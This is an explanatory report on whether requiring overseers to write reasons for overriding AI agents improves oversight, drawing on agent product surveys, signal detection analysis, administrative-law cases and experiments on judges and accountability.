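# Does requiring written reasons for overriding an AI agent improve human oversight?

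## What is an override, and what would count as better oversight?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. A chatbot, by contrast, leaves it to a person to act on its answers. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that act on a user's behalf "under limited direct supervision". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 such products, uses stricter criteria. It counts a product as an agent only if it can make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user, pursue a broad goal by using software tools at least three times without help, change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded instructions across related tasks.

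Agents make mistakes, and some are expensive or irreversible. Organisations that use agents often appoint an overseer, a person with the power to approve, reject, change or stop what the agent does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when needed, and measures its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An override is any act by which an overseer rejects, changes, reverses or stops an agent's action or recommendation. Some organisations require overseers to give written reasons for an override. Whether that improves oversight depends partly on what counts as an improvement.

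### Where a person can step in

Suppose a hypothetical agent pays a company's suppliers. It reads invoices, matches each one to an order, writes to the supplier when something is missing, and schedules the bank transfer. Before a transfer goes out, the overseer can approve it, reject it or edit the amount. While the agent is working, she can interrupt it. Once the money has left, she may be able to reverse the payment, and if the agent goes badly wrong, she can shut it down.

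Real software offers much the same choices. LangChain, whose tools programmers use to build agents, gives people four possible responses when an agent pauses for human input. "Approve" runs the action as proposed. "Edit" runs it with changes, such as a different recipient for an email. "Reject" skips the action and returns feedback to the agent, and "respond" answers a question the agent has asked. For agents that are already running, Feng and colleagues distinguish interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the person does the work directly. Either can leave an action half finished, so designers also have to decide whether the agent should stop at once or complete its current step, and how to undo what it has already done.

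Not every product has all of these controls. Staufer and colleagues, using public documentation up to the end of 2025, found pause or stop mechanisms for 20 of the 30 products they reviewed. Four others run autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms let a customer stop all agents at once but not individual ones. Products also differ in when they ask for approval. Command-line tools ask before they edit files or run commands, while several browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logins and payments. Two of the five browser agents don't let the user intervene between the request and the finished result.

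A control can also exist but be of little use. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* points out that an emergency kill switch depends on someone having foreseen and specified the events that should trigger it, which is hard when agents face novel situations. It adds that some consequential actions may be impossible to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility, alongside monitoring and batch review of actions. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, likewise advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit the human oversight itself.

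A system can require reasons at an approval prompt, where the overseer must click something either way. Requiring them during monitoring is much harder. An overseer who watches an agent and lets it run takes no action for which a system could require a reason, so the record contains only her interruptions.

### The reasons rule

A reasons rule requires the overseer to record a written reason for a decision. These rules may differ greatly between organisations.

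The most important choice for this report is which decisions the rule covers. A one-sided reasons rule applies only to overrides, while a two-sided rule also applies to all approvals or a sample of them. A system can be one-sided without anyone adopting that as a policy. LangChain's scheme attaches feedback to rejections (the documentation gives the example of denying a file deletion and explaining why) but not to approvals. Similarly, in *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of live oversight in which an AI model plays the supervisor, the supervisor returns a single word to let the agent proceed but must add one or two sentences saying why if it intervenes. For approvals, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests prompts at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

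When overseers write their reasons also matters. Writing a reason before the decision takes effect can still change the decision, whereas overseers who write one afterwards are defending a choice they have already made. In an emergency, though, they may have to act first and write the reason later. Mitchell and colleagues also describe an earlier step, in which the overseer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the pull of a suggestion on people who have not yet made up their minds, and it also leaves an audit trail.

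An overseer can give her reason as free text or as a reason code picked from a fixed list. Free text lets her explain what is unusual about a particular invoice. A reason code takes seconds to pick and is easy to count, but it limits her to the reasons that whoever wrote the list thought of.

The reader of a written reason may be a supervisor, an auditor, the person affected by the decision, or nobody. In LangChain, the immediate reader is the agent, which receives the rejection feedback and continues. Gaube and colleagues have auditors in mind, and their template for planning oversight includes recording the rationale for a decision. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that organisations document interventions and their effects, so that people can later judge whether each intervention was appropriate and adjust the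 system. A note good enough to correct an agent, such as "wrong account, use the one in the contract", might not be enough to defend the override in an audit. It is at least as likely that a note good enough for an audit would fail to correct the agent.

Finally, rules differ in what happens when an overseer gives a bad reason. The organisation might do nothing, or a supervisor might send the note back. In the strictest version, the override takes effect only after a second person accepts the reason, so the overseer loses some of the power to override.

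### What the rule might do

There are three predictions to test.

One hope is that requiring written reasons improves the overseer's decisions. To write that the bank details differ from those on file, she must first check the bank details. If she has a hunch she can't put into words, she would look again and catch errors she would otherwise have let through.

Or the rule might produce boilerplate that would fit almost any case. The overseer would decide as she did before and type "not consistent with policy". The entry would protect her if anyone asked about the decision, but the organisation would learn little from the many entries it collected.

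The remaining prediction is that overseers will defer to the agent. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a click and a paragraph, a busy overseer will approve when in doubt. This applies mainly to one-sided rules. A two-sided rule removes the difference in effort but requires more writing. An overseer who rejects 100 of 1,000 proposals writes 100 reasons under a one-sided rule and 1,000 under a two-sided rule that covers every case.

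These effects can occur together in the same office, and even in the same person on different days. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (being in a position to know what matters), self-control and fitting intentions. Requiring written reasons cannot give an overseer causal power if, for example, her stop button does not work. It could plausibly strengthen her self-control, and it could improve her knowledge if it prompts her to check something.

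### Four outcomes and what they cost

Each time the agent proposes an action, the action is right or wrong, and the overseer approves or overrides it. The overseer is correct to approve a right action or override a wrong one. Approving a wrong action is a missed error, and overriding a right one is a needless override.

Suppose the payment agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 80 are wrong. The numbers are invented. Without a reasons rule, the overseer rejects 60 of the 80 wrong proposals and 40 of the 920 right ones. With a one-sided rule, she rejects 45 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones.

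| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 60 | 45 |
| Missed errors | 20 | 35 |
| Needless overrides | 40 | 10 |
| Right proposals approved | 880 | 910 |
| Total mistakes | 60 | 45 |
| Override rate | 10% | 5.5% |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 60% | 82% |

Fifteen more bad payments have gone out. A manager who saw only the last three rows would probably still be pleased, because mistakes are down by a quarter and the overseer interferes less and is usually right when she does.

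Whether the trade is worth it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the number of missed errors and N the number of needless overrides, and let a be the cost of one missed error and b the cost of one needless override. The total loss is

L = aM + bN.

The loss is 20a + 40b without the rule and 35a + 10b with it. The difference is 15a − 30b, so the rule increases the loss when a is greater than 2b, meaning that a missed error is more than twice as harmful as a needless override. In general, the break-even ratio is the fall in needless overrides divided by the rise in missed errors, which here is 30/15, or 2.

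For payments the ratio could easily be far above two. If holding up a good invoice costs £50 in staff time and paying a bad one costs £500, the rule raises the loss from £12,000 to £18,000, although the overseer makes 15 fewer mistakes. The same change in behaviour would be a gain where an agent drafts routine replies and a delay annoys customers more than a small slip does. The formula is a simplification because it assigns the same loss to every missed error, leaves out the time people spend writing and reading reasons, and treats an override of a wrong action as correct even if the overseer's replacement is no better.

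The example also shows why fewer overrides don't necessarily mean better judgment. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying oversight with signal detection theory, which separates two things that error counts combine. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. The standard measure of sensitivity, written d′, equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong proposals that the overseer rejects, F is the share of right proposals that she rejects, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Under the rule, H falls from 75% to 56% and F from 4.3% to 1.1%, but d′ barely changes, going from about 2.39 to 2.45. The overseer can tell bad payments from good ones about as well as before, but she needs stronger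 evidence to reject one.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar separation in terms of payoff. It compares a real decision-maker with an ideal one who follows the AI equally often but uses the available information as well as possible to choose when. The gap between their payoffs is the loss from poorly distinguishing good advice from bad. Any loss the ideal decision-maker still suffers comes from following the AI too often or too seldom.

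The override rate, the share of proposals that overseers override, cannot show on its own whether oversight has improved. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. With the same override rate, the final decisions are 100% accurate if all the overrides fall on the AI's errors and 33.3% accurate if they all fall on its correct recommendations.

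Real data show a pattern similar to the invented one, though from a different intervention. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI set up to be right on exactly 75% of listings. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. From the barest display to the richest, needless overrides fell from 24.2% to 17.0% of all trials, missed errors rose from 14.1% to 16.1%, and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. By the formula above, the richer display does more harm than good if a missed error is more than 3.6 times as harmful as a needless override (7.2 points divided by 2.0). That ratio is rough because the change in missed errors was too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance.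 The direction of the changes fits the researchers' interpretation that people with more information simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Even the most accurate group scored below the 75% it would have reached by always agreeing with the AI.

No one in that experiment had to write reasons, so it offers no evidence on the effect of a reasons rule, but its way of counting errors still applies. *ReplayRCA* applies the same logic to agents, telling its AI supervisor that a needless intervention and a missed mistake both count against it. Any trial of a reasons rule needs to count both, and it needs an independent way of knowing which proposals were wrong. Mishra and colleagues had three automotive experts for that, but a company that rejects a payment never sees what would have happened if the payment had gone through.

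### Can overseers do the job at all?

Requiring written reasons assumes that the overseer can catch the agent's errors, and much research suggests that this is optimistic. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, without checking other information. It leads to errors of commission, such as approving a payment the agent recommends when the order plainly shows a different sum. It also leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking a duplicate invoice because the agent raised no alert. The EU AI Act names automation bias as a hazard in its oversight duties. Mitchell and colleagues describe a further problem with agents, approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they are approving.

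Lawmakers have nonetheless relied on human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they call for a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

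Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts these expectations. People discount accurate recommendations and follow inaccurate ones. Explaining an algorithm's output does not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as the matches were correct. Part of the difficulty is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green also objects on political grounds that having a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame for its failures from the officials who bought it to the reviewer.

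The argument is strong against any policy that installs a reviewer and assumes they will catch errors. It is weaker as a claim that people can never oversee algorithms well, and Green cites an exception, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of the evidence also concerns single predictions, such as a risk score or a face match. Agents may be harder to oversee because they take many steps between the request and the result. But some of their errors are easier to verify, because an overseer can look up a fact such as a supplier's account number, while a prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't be checked when it is made.

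Some of the official guidance in Green's survey also warns that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as solely automated, which gives agencies a motive to want regular disagreement. A rule that requires reasons only for overrides makes each disagreement more work. These pressures move the override rate in opposite directions, regardless of whether the algorithm was right.

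Some agencies, including one in Allegheny County, already require both a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. According to Green, researchers have yet to evaluate this practice. Combining the two requirements will complicate the evaluation, because a fall in overrides might come from the writing or from the supervisor's veto.

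## Why does the law make officials give reasons, and does it work?

Rules for overriding algorithms are recent, but governments have long required officials to explain other decisions. Administrative law, which governs what public agencies may do and how courts check them, requires a written explanation for many important decisions, from a prisoner's minimum term to a national limit on air pollution. Lawyers have argued for decades about what these explanations achieve, and a few researchers have tested their effects.

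Writing reasons is supposed to discipline officials, who may discover as they write that a decision has no good grounds. American judges say that the opinion in such a case "won't write". Reasons also let a court review the decision, since a judge who doesn't know why an agency refused a licence can hardly tell whether the refusal was lawful. They show the person affected that somebody considered her case and help her decide whether to challenge the result. *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz, 2021) explains why this matters more in government than in business. Firms can reward good staff and dismiss bad ones, and voters can remove politicians. Neither method works well on federal judges or career officials, so legal systems make them explain their decisions instead.

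### What courts do with a reason

A duty to write down reasons has little force if nothing depends on what the official writes. American courts have developed several doctrines that make the stated reason matter.

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility holding company convert shares they had bought during its reorganisation into shares of the new company. It relied on what it took to be settled judge-made rules about managers' duties, but the Court found that no such rules covered the case. The Commission's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the refusal anyway. The Court would not consider this argument because it judged the order only on the grounds the Commission had given at the time. When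 the case went back, the Commission reached the same result with a better explanation, based on its own experience and the statute, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

The outcome did change in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis without explaining why. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. When residents sued, his department produced sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Court dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalisations and ordered a review based on the material the Secretary had when he decided. He later reconsidered and could not say that there was no such alternative, and the road through the park was never built.

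*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied the same restriction to explanations from the head of an agency. In 2017 the department's acting secretary ended a programme that protected about 700,000 people, brought to the country as children, from deportation. She said the programme was unlawful. After a judge found her explanation inadequate, her successor wrote a memo that added policy reasons. Five of the nine justices refused to consider the new reasons. They held that the department could elaborate on its original grounds or make a new decision on new grounds, but could not add new grounds to the old decision. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the doctrine exists to stop lawyers inventing reasons in court, and that an agency head speaking for herself is a different matter. He has a point, because a second explanation can be more honest than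 the first, and a new decision takes time. But the majority's rule does more to discourage officials from deciding first and looking for reasons later.

Courts also examine whether a reason supports the decision. In 1981 the federal road-safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and drivers could detach most of those belts, so the agency doubted that the requirement would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not justify giving up on airbags, which the agency had not discussed as a separate option. An agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Many true statements fail that test. For example, an overseer who rejects an invoice because "the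 supplier is new" has not explained why a new supplier makes this payment wrong.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) is the closest of these cases to a dispute about overrides, because it concerned what officials must explain when they depart from an existing position. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had long tolerated isolated swear words on air but stopped in 2004. A lower court wanted the Commission to explain why its original reasons no longer held. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, required less. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old. It must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have come to rely on the old policy. The Court thus rejected the idea that a departure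 always needs more justification than a fresh choice. A rule that requires reasons only for overrides assumes something close to that idea.

Finally, courts sometimes ask whether the stated reason is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting-rights law. The Court accepted that the evidence could support adding the question, but five justices found that the stated reason was a pretext. The Secretary had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Court knew this because the record had grown by more than 12,000 pages after the lawsuit began. Someone who read only the Secretary's written explanation would have had little reason to doubt it.

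### How far the duty extends

The European Union has a general duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union's legal acts, including legislation, to state their reasons. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration by EU institutions. EU courts require reasoning clear enough for those affected to understand and for judges to review, though it need not answer every argument. They can annul a decision solely because its reasons are inadequate.

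English judges have been more cautious. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, confirmed that the common law contains no general duty to give reasons, but found that fairness required them in this case. The Home Secretary decided how many years people convicted of murder had to serve as punishment, after hearing what the judges recommended. Prisoners learned the number but not the reasons for it, so they could not tell whether they had grounds for a challenge. The court held that the Home Secretary must tell each prisoner what the judges had recommended and give reasons if he departed from it.

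That is a one-sided reasons rule, and it looks much like a rule for overriding an AI agent. It works better than it might seem to because the prisoner also learns the substance of the judges' advice, which serves as the explanation if the Home Secretary follows it. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). Councillors had approved a large housing scheme in a protected landscape against their planning officers' advice to scale it down, so they had to explain why. When councillors follow their officers' advice, the officers' published report usually supplies the reasons. But an AI agent might propose a payment with no explanation, or with one that doesn't reflect how it reached the proposal. If someone then approves the payment without comment, nobody's reasons are on record.

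### Commitment and respect

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. For example, if an overseer rejects a payment because the supplier changed its bank details last week, her reason applies to every payment to a supplier whose details have just changed. If she approves one of those tomorrow, she should explain why she treated it differently. Giving the reason commits her to treating such payments alike unless another consideration outweighs it, and others can hold her to that commitment.

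She has also made the commitment before seeing the other cases, which is why Schauer thought decision-makers are sometimes right to keep silent, especially when they are confident about the case in front of them but not about any general rule. Juries give no reasons, and trial judges rule on many objections without them. Some overrides are probably like this. An experienced overseer may correctly sense that an invoice is wrong, even though any rule she could put into words would also catch hundreds of good ones. Under a one-sided reason-giving rule, she also makes commitments only about when to stop the agent, so a later overseer who reads the log will learn little about what she was willing to let through.

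Jerry Mashaw, another American scholar of administrative law, defended reason-giving on political grounds in essays from 2001 and 2007. He argued that because unelected officials have no mandate from voters, their authority depends on showing that their actions make sense under the statute and the evidence. He also saw giving reasons as a form of respect, because a government that acts without them treats people as objects to be managed and ignores their capacity to follow an argument and dispute it. This argument would hold even if giving reasons never improved a decision. It supports telling a supplier why her payment is late much more strongly than it supports keeping an internal log she will never see.

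### Cost, delay and insincerity

The main practical objection to requiring explanations is that they accumulate. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that judges, legislators and the public cannot easily check an expert agency's science, so the law has them check its procedure instead: whether the agency compiled a record, disclosed its information and explained its choice. Each requirement made particular decisions easier to review, but together they made government slower and harder to understand and encouraged officials to write defensively. Caputo calls this combined burden a "scrutability tax". His example is the recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air, which changed one number and took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 public comments, and the introduction to the rule, which Congress had meant to be concise, ran to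 200 pages.

The example doesn't show how much time giving reasons takes, because public consultation and the threat of lawsuits also cause delay, and a pollution limit affects enough people to deserve some care. But there is older evidence that officials avoid decisions they find hard to explain. Some of it comes from *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), in which Mashaw and David Harfst traced the history of the road-safety agency involved in *State Farm*. They argued that strict judicial review had pushed the agency away from writing safety standards and towards recalling defective cars, which courts made easier to justify. Under a one-sided rule, an overseer has an even easier alternative, because she can approve the AI agent's action without giving reasons.

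Caputo proposes moving some of the work from individual decisions to the systems behind them. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI tool, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools to a set standard. One evaluation can serve thousands of decisions, while case-by-case reasons have to be written each time. But an evaluation of the payment agent would not show why an overseer stopped a particular transfer.

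Another objection is that written reasons are often insincere. The American legal realists of the early twentieth century held that judges decide first and reason afterwards, and experiments give this view some support. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn found in 2016 that federal judges treated a defendant more harshly when he was unsympathetic, even though his attitude was legally irrelevant. The judges avoided mentioning sympathy in their reasons, according to *Judge AI* (2026), which compares them with a language model. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges influenced by irrelevant facts could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result.

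Officials sometimes leave legitimate reasons out of their written explanations. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, studied judges who may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. The judges used earlier decisions anyway, but left them out of their written reasons because the rules gave no acceptable way to mention them. In many countries, consulting precedent is a judge's duty. If an organisation offers overseers six reason codes and none of them is "this looks wrong to me", its log will probably have similar gaps.

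### Does writing reasons change the decision?

Even an insincere official may choose more carefully if she can only do what she can defend. The political theorist Jon Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. The most direct test of whether it works in practice comes from China. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, asked serving judges to decide a criminal case after giving some of them grounds to dislike the defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were less influenced by those grounds.

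Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), describes an earlier version of the study, which involved 145 judges on training courses in Zhejiang Province. The judges read about three men who robbed a woman. She chased their motorcycle in her car and hit it, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far and was guilty of manslaughter, and what sentence to impose. Half of them also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money came from a bribe, which another court would deal with. The bribe had no bearing on self-defence.

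Liu then had some judges decide straight away, some write reasons first, and some wait one minute before continuing. The average sentences, in years, were as follows.

| Procedure | Told of the bribe | Not told | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided straight away | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The bribe nearly tripled the sentence among judges who decided straight away, but the gap was about a quarter as large among those who wrote their reasons first. To check that writing did not shrink every difference, Liu gave the same judges a theft case in which some learned that the defendant had recently served time for theft, a fact that should lengthen the sentence. That fact added about a year whether or not the judges wrote reasons. Writing seems to have weakened the effect of the irrelevant fact without changing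 the effect of the relevant one.

The evidence is thinner than the table suggests. Each group had only 20 to 27 judges. Liu estimates that writing shrank the gap in sentences by 0.96 years, with a standard error of 0.53, so a rough 95% range runs from a reduction of about two years to a slight increase. The one-minute wait reduced the gap by about as much as writing did, although that estimate was even less certain. The bribe had no statistically detectable effect on whether the judges convicted, under any of the procedures. Judges who decided straight away took 206 seconds on average, those who had to wait took 284, and those who wrote took 322. Perhaps writing helped mainly by slowing judges down. If so, an organisation that only wants calmer decisions could add a delay to its approval screen instead of requiring written reasons.

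The task also differs from most oversight. Liu's judges already had the relevant facts and needed to ignore an irrelevant one. An overseer more often needs to notice something, such as an account number that doesn't match. The experiment doesn't show that writing reasons helps with noticing, though it might help by giving the overseer more time to look.

Another experiment in the dissertation suggests that the timing of the reasons matters. In the case the judges were given, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had injured a pedestrian, and the law required him to pay full compensation. All the judges wrote reasons. Of those who wrote them before the verdict, 24 of 37 awarded the full amount, compared with 14 of 44 who gave the verdict first. The judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions (56% against 69%). Liu thinks those who gave the verdict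 first had used their reasons to persuade themselves. Many approval screens use this less promising order, with a box for reasons appearing only after the overseer clicks "reject".

Applying the law more strictly does not necessarily make a decision better, and some readers will think the judges who spared the motorcyclist were right. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, observe that earlier studies of reason-giving examined bias and neglected such hard cases, where the formal rule conflicts with a fair result. It is also uncertain whether more thought leads people to apply rules more strictly. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judges, cites a study in which law students were more likely to follow the law straightforwardly when they were short of time. The survey cites only Liu's article for the claim that reasons written in advance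 reduce bias, so for now that claim depends mostly on one researcher's work with judges in one province.

Who writes the reasons may matter too. In a test added to the published version of Liu's study, judges delegated the writing, as many do to their clerks, and this strengthened their bias. An overseer can now delegate the writing to software. Liu and Li (2024) describe a process in which the judge decides, an AI system drafts the reasoning and the judge revises it. They suggest that this could reinforce whatever the judge already believed, but their experiment with judges produced mixed evidence.

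The best evidence from real decisions comes from American government contracts. Stiglitz studied a programme that reserves some federal contracts for small firms whose owners are socially and economically disadvantaged. Until March 2011, officials could award these contracts without competition and without explaining why. From then on, for contracts worth more than $20 million, an official who wanted to skip competition had to write a justification, get it approved and publish it. The legal test for when competition was necessary stayed the same. Because smaller contracts were exempt from the new requirement, Stiglitz could compare how large and small contracts changed.

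He used about 2,300 new contracts from 2007 to 2015. The share of large contracts that agencies opened to competition rose by about 35 percentage points relative to the smaller ones, with a 95% range of roughly 15 to 55. The working paper also compared contracts just above and just below $20 million and found a bigger effect. Stiglitz (2025), the published version, casts doubt on that comparison because sophisticated parties had arranged for contracts to fall on the side of the $20 million line that suited them, but the main result remained.

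The rule required officials to give reasons for one choice but not the other, and they made the choice they had to explain much less often. Congress wanted more competition, so it could call that a success. The study does not show whether the government got better work or lower prices, or how many of the abandoned awards would have been sensible. Agencies also awarded fewer large contracts under the programme. Firms with tribal connections became less likely to win them and firms around Washington more likely, which Stiglitz thinks may be because the Washington firms had access to lawyers who are good at writing justifications. If a company required reasons only for overriding an AI agent, staff would probably override it less often, including in some cases where they should.

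### How an override rule differs

Most of the duties in this section apply whichever way the official decides. The road-safety agency had to justify dropping the airbag requirement, and it would have had to justify keeping it if carmakers had sued instead. Exceptions include *Doody*, the procurement rule, and the requirement that American agencies generally state their grounds for denying a written application but not for granting one. These one-sided duties usually protect whoever stands to lose. A denial hurts the applicant, and a contract awarded without competition may hurt taxpayers. An override rule requires reasons only for disagreeing with the machine, even where, as with the payment agent, a mistaken approval is likely to cost more than a mistaken rejection.

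People affected by a legal decision also have a motive to read the reasons closely. Someone who has lost her benefits will check the explanation line by line, because finding a flaw could get her benefits back. Hardly anyone reads an override log that way. A supplier whose payment is late might, if the company let her see it. But if a rule requires reasons only for overrides, an approval leaves nothing to read, and the people it harms may never learn that an overseer had the chance to stop it.

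Courts that review officials' decisions can set them aside, and they don't report to the officials who made them. Engel's survey describes an experiment in which the prospect of appeal made people in the role of judge more accurate. Mere exposure may do less. Liu told about half of a group of some fifty judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously, and he found no difference in what they decided. An overseer's reasons usually go to her own manager, who may care more about how quickly payments go out. The officials in Stiglitz's study had to obtain approval and publish their justifications as well as write them, so the 35-point effect he found reflects all three requirements together. A company that requires only the writing has no good reason to expect an effect of that size.

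## Does having to justify a decision make people think better?

A reasons rule puts overseers under what psychologists call accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone else. Expecting to explain a decision to a manager in person is enough to create it, even with nothing in writing, whereas filling in a form that nobody reads creates hardly any. Psychologists have run experiments on accountability since the 1970s. Most had nothing to do with machines, but they measured how people think when they know they will have to explain themselves, which lawyers have mostly had to assume.

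### How people respond to an audience

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model that Philip Tetlock had proposed in 1985. It assumes that people prefer not to think harder than they must. If they know what their audience believes and have not yet taken a position, the easiest course is to agree. If they don't know what the audience believes, they can't simply agree, so they try to anticipate a critic's objections, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. People who have already committed themselves spend most of their effort defending the commitment, which he calls defensive bolstering.

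An overseer of the payment agent will lean towards approving if her manager complains about late payments. If she doesn't know what her reviewer thinks, she will look for weaknesses in both choices. Once she has clicked "reject", she will look for reasons why rejecting was right.

The experiment's 325 participants gave their opinions on four political disputes of the time: the death penalty, racial quotas, a freeze on nuclear weapons and tuition fees at the University of California. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew this person was liberal, some knew the person was conservative, and the rest knew nothing about the person's views. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and half afterwards. All knew from the start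 whether they would have to justify their opinions, and to whom.

Raters scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the writer saw only one side, a 3 meant she recognised competing considerations, and a 5 meant she weighed them against each other. The opinion scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views.

| Audience | Complexity, wrote first | Complexity, wrote after | Opinion, wrote first | Opinion, wrote after |
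|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The most complex thinking came from people who wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions and didn't know their audience's views. Accountability made thinking simpler among people who gave their opinions first. People who answered anonymously wrote equally complex thoughts in either order. People became one-sided only if they had both taken a position and expected to defend it.

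Only participants who wrote first shifted their opinions towards a known audience, by 0.69 points towards the liberal and 0.43 towards the conservative. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected people to shift almost automatically, whatever the order. They think those who wrote first used the time to imagine the other person's point of view and partly adopted it.

Liu's judges seemed less biased when they wrote their reasons before the verdict, but Tetlock's experiment complicates that lesson. In it, writing first made people more self-critical if they didn't know what their audience wanted and more compliant if they did. A company that moves the reasons box ahead of the approve and reject buttons could get either result, depending on whether its overseers think they know what their manager wants.

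The experiment can't show that anyone judged better, because opinions about the death penalty can't be checked against a correct answer. Even the best group scored only 2.05, about halfway between seeing one side and seeing two. The audience was also another participant, who had no power over them. People might drift more toward the views of a manager who decides their pay, though that is a guess. There is some evidence that professionals drift too. In *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), staff from several agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and they sometimes favoured what was acceptable to the group they answered to.

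### When accountability helps

The best-known attempt to reconcile the mixed results is Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, care more about how people reach their judgments than about which result they reach, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

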